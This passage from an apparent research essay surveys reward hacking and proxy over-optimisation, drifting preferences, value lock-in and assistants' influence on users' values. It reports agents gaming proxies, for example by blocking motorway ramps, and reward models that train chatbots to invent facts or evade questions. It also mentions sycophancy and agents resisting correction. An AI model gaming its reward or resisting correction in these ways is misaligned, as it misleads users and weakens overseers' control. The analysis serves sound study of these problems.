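The bound in the last row guarantees nothing, because the loss over 1,000 steps can't exceed 1,000 points anyway. If the evaluator has also picked the wrong self, and that self's scores differ from the right self's by up to w per step, the bound rises by another 2wH.

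Ageing does no harm under the initial-reward standard, which ignores later preferences. It also does less harm if people's preferences settle down. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on learning from users whose tastes drift, argues that preferences stabilise after a period of change. If Alice's preferences moved for 20 steps and then stopped, the bound over 100 steps would be about 5.6 instead of 11.9. But δ also has to cover any change the agent causes in a person's preferences. Showing Bob conspiracy content once moves his score for it from −100 to 100, which is too large a change for a small δ to cover.

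### Small average errors

The bound is also less reassuring than it looks because ε is the largest error on any step the agent could bring about, which developers can't measure. Instead, they measure the average error on data similar to their training data.

Suppose a proxy is exactly right except in one situation, which it overrates by a full point. If that situation makes up 1% of the data, the proxy's average error is 0.01, the same as ε in the table. But an agent looking for high scores has an incentive to seek out that situation, and if it does so at each of 100 steps, it could lose nearly 100 points, not 2.

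*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. A language model initially gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so average acceptability starts at about 0.74. The proxy used to train the model mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature, which is strong enough in the third answer to give it the highest score. On the model's ordinary output the proxy looks informative, because it ranks the first answer above the second and the third rarely appears. As training optimizes the proxy more strongly, the model gives the third answer more often and average acceptability falls towards 0.4.

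Real reward models also learn to reward irrelevant features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### Proxies that no agent can game

Could developers find a proxy that stays safe however an agent optimises it? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that

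J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It gives no reward for the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

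That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic half the time earns 0.5 under both functions. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's function, so the two functions rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the available policies include some policy together with all slight adjustments of its probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true function does, or if one of the two functions is constant. The argument is short for an agent that can choose at random, at the start, which policy to follow:

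1. Suppose the two functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best under both and a policy that is worst under both.
2. Under the true function, any policy π is worth the same as some mixture that follows the best policy with probability α and the worst otherwise. Under the proxy, π is worth the same as a mixture with probability β.
3. If α and β differed, a mixture with a probability between them would beat π under one function and lose to it under the other. The pair would then be hackable.
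4. So α equals β for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies alike.

Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy scores doesn't help. If the list of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. But a language model chooses words by probabilities that training can adjust slightly, so the negative result seems to be the relevant one for chatbots.

The definition of hackability is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if it gives a low score to a policy that solves climate change, even though a dishwashing robot would never find such a policy. Optimising a hackable proxy could make things worse, but the definition doesn't specify how likely that is. Bob's two reward functions are hackable with respect to each other, since they rank "always show" and "never show" in opposite orders. Using the wrong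 one is therefore at least as dangerous as using a badly learned proxy.

### Staying near familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more forgiving definition. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. A reward function counts as a proxy if its scores correlate positively (r > 0) with the true rewards over the steps the base policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

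In one simulation, an agent controls a few self-driving cars to help manage traffic. The true aim is short journeys, but the agent is trained to maximise average speed as a proxy. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. The agent, however, parks its cars across the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

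Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) × (G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Here χ² measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. The bound applies only if the agent never does anything that the base policy never does. If χ² = 1 and r = 0.9, the proxy must rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any gain in true reward. If r = 0.5 instead, it must rise by more than 0.87.

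This suggests training the agent on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Ordinary RLHF penalises a different quantity, the KL divergence between the agent's choices and the base policy's choices in each situation. The difference matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent that gives slightly too little insulin each time makes choices close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. These were the true rewards, where higher is better:

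| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

The chatbot column shows only a small advantage over the usual penalty, partly because a chatbot trained on single answers has no later situations to drift into. The results also somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who can't observe the true reward has to guess the strength, since the formula for it depends on r, which is a correlation with the true reward. Staying close to a base policy also doesn't help if that policy is a recommender that already turns people into conspiracy theorists.

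### Over-optimisation since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained proxies on its judgements, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

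R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before.

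More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much extra data helps. It proves that the true gain can't grow faster than roughly √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. The proof models the possible answers' rewards as independent draws from a bell curve. The predicted dependence on M fitted well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Those experiments increased the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, but √(log M) rises by only about 40% over that range. Nobody has yet tested the law with human judges.

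### Equal accuracy, opposite faults

Developers usually test a reward model by how often it picks the answer labeled as better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that the best models had passed 95% on RewardBench, a popular early test. The best score on JudgeBench, which asks which of two answers is more correct, was only 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench built on prompts that earlier tests hadn't used. Part of the drop comes from the format, since most items ask for the best of four answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) adds that these tests mostly use general standards such as correctness and helpfulness. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model captures what a particular person wants.

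Even a fair accuracy test can fail to show how far a reward model misses what people want. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two small reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, on the same kind of comparisons until both were 79.8% accurate. They then trained language models against each. Between 41% and 66% of the resulting gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off rather than collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

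They also asked the trained models ordinary factual questions, and questions about books, laws and towns that don't exist:

| Language model | Trained against | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Neither | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Neither | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 10% | 100% |
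| Qwen | Llama reward model | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama reward model | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident detail, so language models trained against it learned to make things up. The Llama one gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, so language models trained against it learned to explain how one might look up the answer without giving it. The two reward models had the same accuracy, so that figure couldn't be used to predict which behaviour each would produce. These models have one to two billion parameters, so the percentages probably don't carry over to current systems, but the point about accuracy doesn't depend on size.

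### Preferences that move during data collection

All of these experiments use a fixed gold standard. If people's preferences change while developers are collecting comparisons, an ordinary reward model averages over the change as if it were noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead let the reward depend on time, so that the probability of preferring answer a to answer a′ for a prompt x at time t is σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t)). To estimate the rewards at the present time T, they weight each comparison from an earlier time t by γ^(T − t − 1), with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison's weight halves about every 14 time steps.

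They assume that the underlying preferences move by at most B in total, the "variation budget", but make no assumption about when. For a simple class of policies, they prove a bound on the loss at time T that scales roughly as B^(1/2) n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data when preferences drift, compared with 4 times when they are fixed.

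The experiments used Llama-2-7B and simulated the drift. In one, the preferred answers to survey questions gradually changed from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The weighted method predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the unweighted methods. When preferences changed abruptly near the end, the gap reached 20 percentage points. Weighting did not reduce accuracy when preferences stayed the same.

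Weighting recent answers more heavily keeps a reward model current only while developers keep collecting data. It also favours a person's latest preferences, so if a recommender changes what Bob wants, the method discounts the answers he gave before as out of date.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

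Some of that is inconsistency, since the figure includes repeats within one session. But models fitted to a person's separate sessions also agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. For the 153 least consistent people, a personal model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 most consistent, and in three of four tests it kept rising as people answered more questions after training. Two weeks of hypothetical choices can't show how the accuracy of a model of Alice would change over a year.

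Interpreting the changes is the harder problem for an evaluator. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, a model should ignore the change, but if they had worked out what they cared about, the model should adapt to it. Keswani and colleagues found that they couldn't tell which explanation was right from the choices alone.

### Wants and mistakes

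That limit is a general one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Suppose the observer knows exactly what Alice would do in every situation. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

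- She wants to do exactly what she does, and acts on it rationally.
- She wants nothing in particular, and acts out of fixed habit.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Any reward function fits Alice's observed behaviour, because a planner could produce that behaviour regardless of the rewards. As a result, whatever policy an agent follows on her behalf, some reward function consistent with her behaviour gives that policy at least half the maximum possible regret.

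Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do when too many fit, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The three silly explanations are about as short as any can be, since they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of Alice's biases is and where it applies. And if a sensible explanation is correct, reversing both her wants and her planner gives an explanation of about the same length in which she wants the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this result about reversal, given a reasonable programming language, but they offer only informal arguments that sensible explanations are long.

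Because people still manage to read one another, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they didn't learn these from observation alone. RLHF builds in a similar assumption through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which people tend to choose what they want more, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. Other assumptions let developers use more evidence. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a particular link between hesitation and preference, which lets its models learn from response times as well as choices. In its experiments, models trained only on choices did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of people, and adding response times nearly closed the gap.

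An assistant should ask Alice what she wants, but her answer is more behaviour to interpret. Using it requires assuming that she knows her own mind and reports it honestly. That assumption is usually good, but it is weakest when something has been influencing her thinking, which is when the evaluator most needs it to hold.

### What data can and cannot supply

The standards differ in how much they ask of the data:

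| Standard | What the evaluator has to know | What data can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the start | How the first self scores situations far ahead | Answers about imagined situations |
| Preferences in the moment | Every self's scores on a common scale | Each self's scores, but not the common scale |
| Preferences in hindsight | The final self's scores | Ratings from earlier users, once they have finished |
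| Idealised preferences | The scores of a self nobody has met | Partial evidence, from informing people and asking again |
| Preferences without the agent | What this person would have wanted | Average differences between groups |
| Weighted sum of selves | A common scale and the weights | Neither |
| A veto for every self | The scores of every self the agent could produce | The scores of selves who have existed |
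| How preferences changed | What the agent did, and whether it was legitimate | Much of what it did |

The common scale, the weights, the idealised self and the line between legitimate and illegitimate change all depend on assumptions that evaluators can't check against any dataset. Evaluators who rely on these assumptions should state them so that others can dispute them. Standards based on initial or final preferences need the fewest such assumptions. That may be why developers so often end up with something like them, but it isn't a reason to think that a person's initial or final self is the right one to judge by.

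Once an evaluator has chosen a self who can answer questions, she can test whether a proxy is good enough for a particular agent. A high score on the proxy won't do, and neither will accuracy on old data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, recommends fresh human judgements, prompts designed to cause failures, safety tests and checks on calibration. Given the results above, a reasonable test would go like this:

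1. Train the agent on the proxy as hard as the developers intend to for release.
2. Sample steps from what that agent does, and search separately for steps where the proxy gives suspiciously high scores.
3. Ask the chosen self to compare them with what the base policy would have done, and keep the answers out of training.
4. Compare the gain in those judgements with the gain in proxy score, and stop optimising at the point where the judgements stop improving.
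5. Repeat the test every few weeks, asking some questions twice in one session to separate inconsistency from change.

The sample has to be large if rare failures matter. If evaluators check 300 random steps and find no serious failures, they can be 95% confident only that the serious failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that takes thousands of steps a day could still fail seriously dozens of times a day at that rate. Checking more often also seems to work better than penalising more heavily. When Wang and colleagues checked answers against the gold score during training and penalised the overrated ones, checking 20% of answers gave better results than checking 2% with penalties ten times as large.

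Like relearning, this test can't protect Bob once the system has converted him, because his fresh and honest judgements would agree with the proxy's.

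## Whether a fixed standard locks in today's values

If an assistant relies on an old reward model, it may keep serving wants that its user has given up. If millions of people use such assistants, the same error could slow or stop changes in a whole society's values. The philosopher William MacAskill is among those who fear this kind of value lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson worries more that values will drift somewhere worse if nothing holds them in place. Fixing an evaluation standard for good may contribute to lock-in, but always adopting people's latest preferences offers no protection against drift.

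### How values could persist

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, and they have nearly always failed. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list some causes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour different values, and rebellion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove all of these causes:

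- An institution could store its founding values in digital minds and consult them about new cases. With error correction and copies in many places, the record need never decay.
- AI systems could replace officials and soldiers, who have aims of their own. To catch drift, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original system and have it check the others' decisions.
- If the institution were already dominant, it could detect and stop any attempt to build a rival.

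They conclude that such an institution could feasibly last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they say much less about whether anyone would build one.

MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have such lasting effects. In his main example, a dominant power has an AGI enforce a constitution and keeps the original copy of the AGI to interpret it, as if the US Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. The rulers wouldn't need this technology at the start if they could secure power for ten years, then use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He also expects people to choose the values of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their children, so new generations might stop bringing new moral views.

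Hanson doubts much of this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that cities and nations outlive any person, but their values change. Software doesn't age, but it changes too. A long life is therefore not enough to lock in values. Some power would also have to keep its values stable while taking over the world. Finnveden and his co-authors themselves cite an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

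Besides long life, their argument depends on exact copying, constant checking and overwhelming force, none of which comes with an ordinary reward model. Developers retrain their models, and customers can switch to a competitor. A fixed standard is most dangerous when its owners can stop anyone from replacing it, or when the agent resists correction, as an agent that plans for changes to its reward function may do.

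### How values could drift

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver corrects errors faster than the bends and bumps produce them. Cultures stay adaptive, helping their members survive and multiply, only if they vary enough and unsuccessful ones disappear quickly enough. Three hundred years ago, he argues, there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease tested them constantly, and neighbours soon replaced any that went wrong.

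Since then, conditions have begun to change much faster, elites around the world have come to share one culture, and cultures now rarely die. Businesses still test new products against one another, but individuals can't easily test a new social norm on their own. Hanson therefore expects shared norms to drift, and thinks low fertility is the most plausible example. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, to become dominant within a few centuries.

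This is a broad historical argument, not a test. An adaptive culture also isn't necessarily good, since it could maintain its population by denying women any choice about having children. Hanson replies that a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything else in the long run. That is a reason to care about survival, but it doesn't show that values are better when they help a culture survive.

Hanson and MacAskill both distrust a world with one culture or one power. MacAskill wants many different values to survive while people reflect, possibly for centuries. Hanson supports his call for more political experiments, but warns that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between values could itself cause lock-in. Both therefore have grounds to object to a single standard for everyone's assistant, even one that its owners update every week.

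### A model of changing norms

Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. A list of numbers, V, represents a person's values. Her assistant keeps a record of them, M. A third list, E, represents the environment, meaning the values that would serve her best under current conditions. At each time step, the model applies these rules:

- **The record catches up with the person.** By the averaging rule from the discussion of weighted selves, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V.
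- **The person changes.** New V = V + w_explore × noise + w_soc × (her neighbours' average − V) + α(M − V) + w_learn(E − V). She experiments a little, conforms to her neighbours, moves towards her assistant's record, and learns from her surroundings.
- **Values that fit the environment are useful.** The utility of acting on values x is U(x) = exp(−β‖x − E‖²), which is 1 for a perfect fit and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.
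- **She uses an assistant that seems to match her.** The probability that she delegates a task is P = exp(−γ‖V − M‖²).
- **The assistant acts on its record.** Total utility is (1 − P)U(V) + P × U(M).

The researchers call α "alignment strength" and acknowledge in a footnote that this usage may not be standard. In these equations, α is only the strength of a pull towards a record of the person's past values. This pull necessarily slows her adaptation to new conditions, so the direction of the main result is largely built into the model. The researchers also chose the parameters themselves and used no human data. The model can still help an evaluator see how long the delay would be and what would shorten it.

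Suppose that E moves at a constant velocity v, and leave out the noise and the neighbours. Eventually V and M move at the same velocity, each some distance behind:

1. The record moves by λ(V − M) per step. For this to equal v, the record must trail the person by v/λ.
2. The person moves by w_learn(E − V) − α(V − M) per step, and V − M is v/λ. For this to equal v, w_learn(E − V) must be v + αv/λ.
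3. Dividing by w_learn gives a lag of (α + λ)/(λ × w_learn) times v.

With the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w_learn = 0.05, the person lags by 0.2/0.005 = 40 times the distance the environment moves in one step. With no pull from the assistant, the lag is 20 times that distance. In general, the assistant multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ, so even a strong pull adds little lag if the record is up to date.

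The same equations give the speed of recovery if the environment jumps once and then stays put. After the first few steps, the remaining gap shrinks at a rate r, the smaller solution of r² − (α + λ + w_learn)r + λ × w_learn = 0. With w_learn at 0.05, the results are:

| Pull (α) | Speed of the record (λ) | Lag, in steps of drift | Steps for the gap to halve after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 14 |
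| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 89 |

Doubling the lag does not always reduce total utility much. At the default speed of 0.002 per step in a constant direction, total utility falls from about 0.993 without the pull to 0.980 with it. Large shocks have a greater effect.

### Shocks, flattery and slow institutions

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated the full model, usually with 1,000 person-assistant pairs and 60 dimensions of value. In one experiment, they moved the environment by 0.8 and counted the steps until average utility regained 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α increased, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

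They also tried a shock of 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. People with α = 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants because the assistants still matched them. The researchers describe this group as trapped. But if a gap takes 89 steps to halve, the 120 steps after the shock are too few for a near-full recovery. They also prove that, with any positive parameters, the system settles, and that when everyone faces the same unchanging environment, it settles at the values that fit that environment. Lock-in in this model is therefore a long delay, which is much weaker than the permanence MacAskill fears.

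Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter and agree, makes an outdated record harder to notice. The model represents sycophancy with an index, s, between 0 and 1, so that the probability of delegating is exp(−γ(1 − s)‖V − M‖²). Suppose a person's values are 0.5 away from her assistant's outdated record of them and γ has its default value of 5. She delegates 29% of her tasks if s is 0 and 88% if s is 0.9. The pull on her values is α(M − V) regardless of how much she uses the assistant, so sycophancy in these equations lowers her utility without slowing her change of values. A fuller model would presumably link sycophancy to that change.

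Delays can also spread from people to institutions. In one extension, outside pressures push the environment at a speed v_exo, while institutions pull it towards people's average values with strength κ. It then moves at

v_exo / (1 + (κ/w_learn)(1 + α/λ))

If κ is 0.05, norms move at half of v_exo when the assistants exert no pull and at a third of v_exo with the default pull. When people adapt slowly, their institutions also change more slowly, which leaves people with less to adapt to.

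The researchers propose weakening the pull and updating the record faster whenever a person falls far behind the environment. This works in the simulation because the program has access to E. A real assistant would have to estimate which values now suit the person best, which is close to choosing an evaluation standard for her. The researchers also admit that the model treats every change in the environment as one that people ought to follow. If a society begins to abandon human rights, a pull towards its older values might be useful protection.

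### Values that developers write down

Assistants don't follow only their users. Developers also train them on published standards such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out goals, prohibitions and ways of resolving conflicts. Tomašev and colleagues represent such a document as a fixed point, C, which pulls on every assistant's record with strength w_const. Once the record has settled, the resulting pull on each user has strength

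α_const = α × w_const/(λ + w_const)

Suppose two separate groups would be best served by opposite values, +1 and −1, and C is 0. If w_const equals λ and the other settings keep their defaults, α_const is 0.05. The groups' values then settle at +0.5 and −0.5, so the document halves the difference between them.

A fixed document, C, does more harm when the environment keeps moving, because it falls further behind at every step, while a record that follows the user stays a constant distance behind. With the same numbers, people's values in the model move at only half the speed of the environment, so the gap between them grows without limit. This is the closest the model comes to permanent lock-in, and it happens only if nobody ever revises C.

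Developers do replace these documents. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers described training a model on a charter of principles, and in January 2026 the company published a new constitution. The company writes the text and decides when to change it. It can invite the public to help, as in the 2024 project *Collective Constitutional AI*, which drew its principles from public deliberation. Tomašev and colleagues report that the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well as before on standard benchmarks. But consulting people about a draft doesn't give them the power to demand or block a revision.

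Revising a standard keeps it from going out of date but leaves the developer in control. When a company changes C, it shifts the direction in which it influences all of its users at once. A promise to keep revising the document is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. A stronger clause would specify who can require a review, what evidence they can rely on, and who outside the company can object.

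Anthropic's constitution also distinguishes clear rules from judgment. Rules are predictable and easy to check but can work badly in unforeseen cases, while judgment can adapt to new circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues think favouring judgment should make a constitution more robust to social change. Favouring judgment also makes drift harder to detect, because a model's behaviour can change while the text stays the same.

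### Looking for a feedback loop

A different kind of lock-in could arise if a model learns from everyone and then influences everyone. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop can lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs. In their mathematical model, one assistant and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number:

1. Each person takes a noisy measurement.
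2. She tells the assistant her overall estimate and how confident she is.
3. The assistant combines everyone's estimates and announces the result.
4. She combines the announcement with her own measurements, as if it were independent evidence.

The error comes in step 4. The announcement already includes what she said earlier, so she counts her own evidence twice. She then reports the result, and the assistant passes the inflated confidence on to everyone else.

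Let *a* be the weight that the assistant gives to each person's reported confidence, and *b* the weight that each person gives to the assistant's. In a group of N people, each trip around the loop multiplies the repeated confidence by (N − 1)ab. If this factor is more than 1, the repeated confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate, so early errors are never corrected. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging on the true number. If the factor is 1 or less, the group is certain to converge on it. With 100 people, the factor exceeds 1 if *a* and *b* are both slightly above 0.1.

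The theorem doesn't show how far from the truth the group ends up, so the group could still be very close to it. A large population won't necessarily reach the threshold, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. Fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge also counteract the loop. The model is about facts, and it applies to values only if people also treat an assistant's moral opinions as independent evidence.

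The researchers next used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and an authority they trusted. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The convergence is unsurprising, since the simulated people all consulted the same authority and received no new evidence. The move towards extremes is more interesting, but it may reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises arguments more than how people respond to them.

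For evidence from real users, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (unrelated). Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

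They also tested whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test (p < 0.05 for each). At the last GPT-3.5 switch, however, four of the five other measures showed no significant change. They then studied the most active 1% of users, controlling for factors such as language and the user's identity. All six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were significant, and the main measure had a p-value of 0.07.

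Other explanations fit these findings. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference in moral and political concepts. Something else may have changed at about the same time as a switch. A new version might answer differently for reasons unrelated to what it learned from users, and people would then change what they asked. A narrower range of topics also doesn't show that people's values have become more alike, since a thousand users could all ask about abortion and still disagree about it as much as before. The data are a reason to investigate the loop, but they don't establish that it exists.

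### Whether past change is progress

One response to lock-in is to train AI systems to anticipate moral change. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project with the same lead author, is a set of tests for this built from 38 gigabytes of historical text dated from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, the researchers trained two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on that century's texts, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They used each model's answers to 5,104 questions about morals and worldviews to describe its values with 19 numbers.

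The tests move forward one century at a time and set three tasks:

- **Follow.** The AI system learns from the preferences of each century's model and scores well if its own values stay close to them.
- **Predict.** It sees the same changing preferences but scores well for being close to the values of later centuries.
- **Co-evolve.** Its answers also become training data for the model that represents people. The score depends on how close that model comes to the values of later centuries.

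The simplest method retrains the system on each century's preferences, much like regularly relearning Alice's reward model. A more ambitious method projects earlier changes forward and trains on the predicted preferences. Neither method consistently scored higher. When both used direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, retraining scored 31.7 on prediction, against 31.3 for the best projection. On co-evolution, the best projection scored 39.0 and retraining 36.7. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Nearly all the documents are in English, and the century models reproduce historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

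Two of the three tasks in Qiu and colleagues' benchmark reward closeness to later values, although the researchers say they make no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. A system that helped move 19th-century values toward those of the 20th century would gain points even where the later values were worse. The benchmark can test whether a system predicts changes in values, but somebody still has to judge whether those changes were improvements.

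Agreement with present values is poor evidence of progress, because people today judge past values by standards that the past produced. If values had wandered at random for eight centuries, people at the end would still tend to find more recent centuries more agreeable, because values would have had less time to change since then. The abolition of slavery is the best example for the view that later values tend to be better, but judgments about it face the same problem.

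How a change came about is better evidence of whether it was good. If people gave up a practice because they learned more about its victims or could no longer defend it in argument, their earlier selves might have accepted the same reasons. If they gave it up because the economy changed or a conqueror forced them to, the change could still be good, but the fact that it happened is weaker evidence of that. MacAskill thinks reason, reflection and empathy are the most important ways to improve moral views. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has played a large part in changing values so far. Historians could examine this disagreement case by case, and an evaluator would learn more from that than from a trend line through nine centuries.

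### Evidence that could settle the dispute

To test the model by Tomašev and colleagues directly, researchers could randomly give some people assistants whose memories of their values update daily, monthly or never, and give others no personalised assistant. They would ask participants about their values before the experiment starts and repeatedly for at least a year after. If assistants pull people towards their recorded values, the values of people whose assistants have the oldest memories should change most slowly, especially after a major event. The results would also provide an estimate of α, which is currently only assumed, and show whether people whose assistants adapt quickly move further away from values they still endorse after reflection.

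To test the loop between models and populations, researchers need to compare models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials with their own chatbots, and that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter what a chatbot shows people. A company could train two models that differ only in whether their training includes recent user data, and release them to random groups on the same day. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of training on user data from the effect of releasing a new version. Researchers would also need to ask people what they believe, because the topics in chat logs are a poor measure of belief.

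None of these trials would show which changes count as progress. Researchers could tell people about a change and ask whether they accept the reasons for it, but the assistants might already have influenced their answers.

No experiment can test the claim that an AGI-run institution could preserve its values for millions of years, but people can watch for the conditions that such lock-in would require. They can check whether users can still leave, whether competing systems use different standards, and whether anyone outside the company or government that controls a standard can force a change to it.

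## Whether AI systems learn to change the people who judge them

A fixed standard may keep people's values from changing, while a standard based on their current or final preferences can reward an agent for changing them. How much that incentive matters in practice depends on whether AI systems can shift what people think and want, whether training rewards them for doing so, and whether the systems people now use do it. These questions are separate because a chatbot may change minds when researchers tell it to without having learned to do so for a better rating, and it may flatter its users without changing their preferences.

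### Whether AI systems can shift people's views

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side. Everyone then answered a survey about social media.

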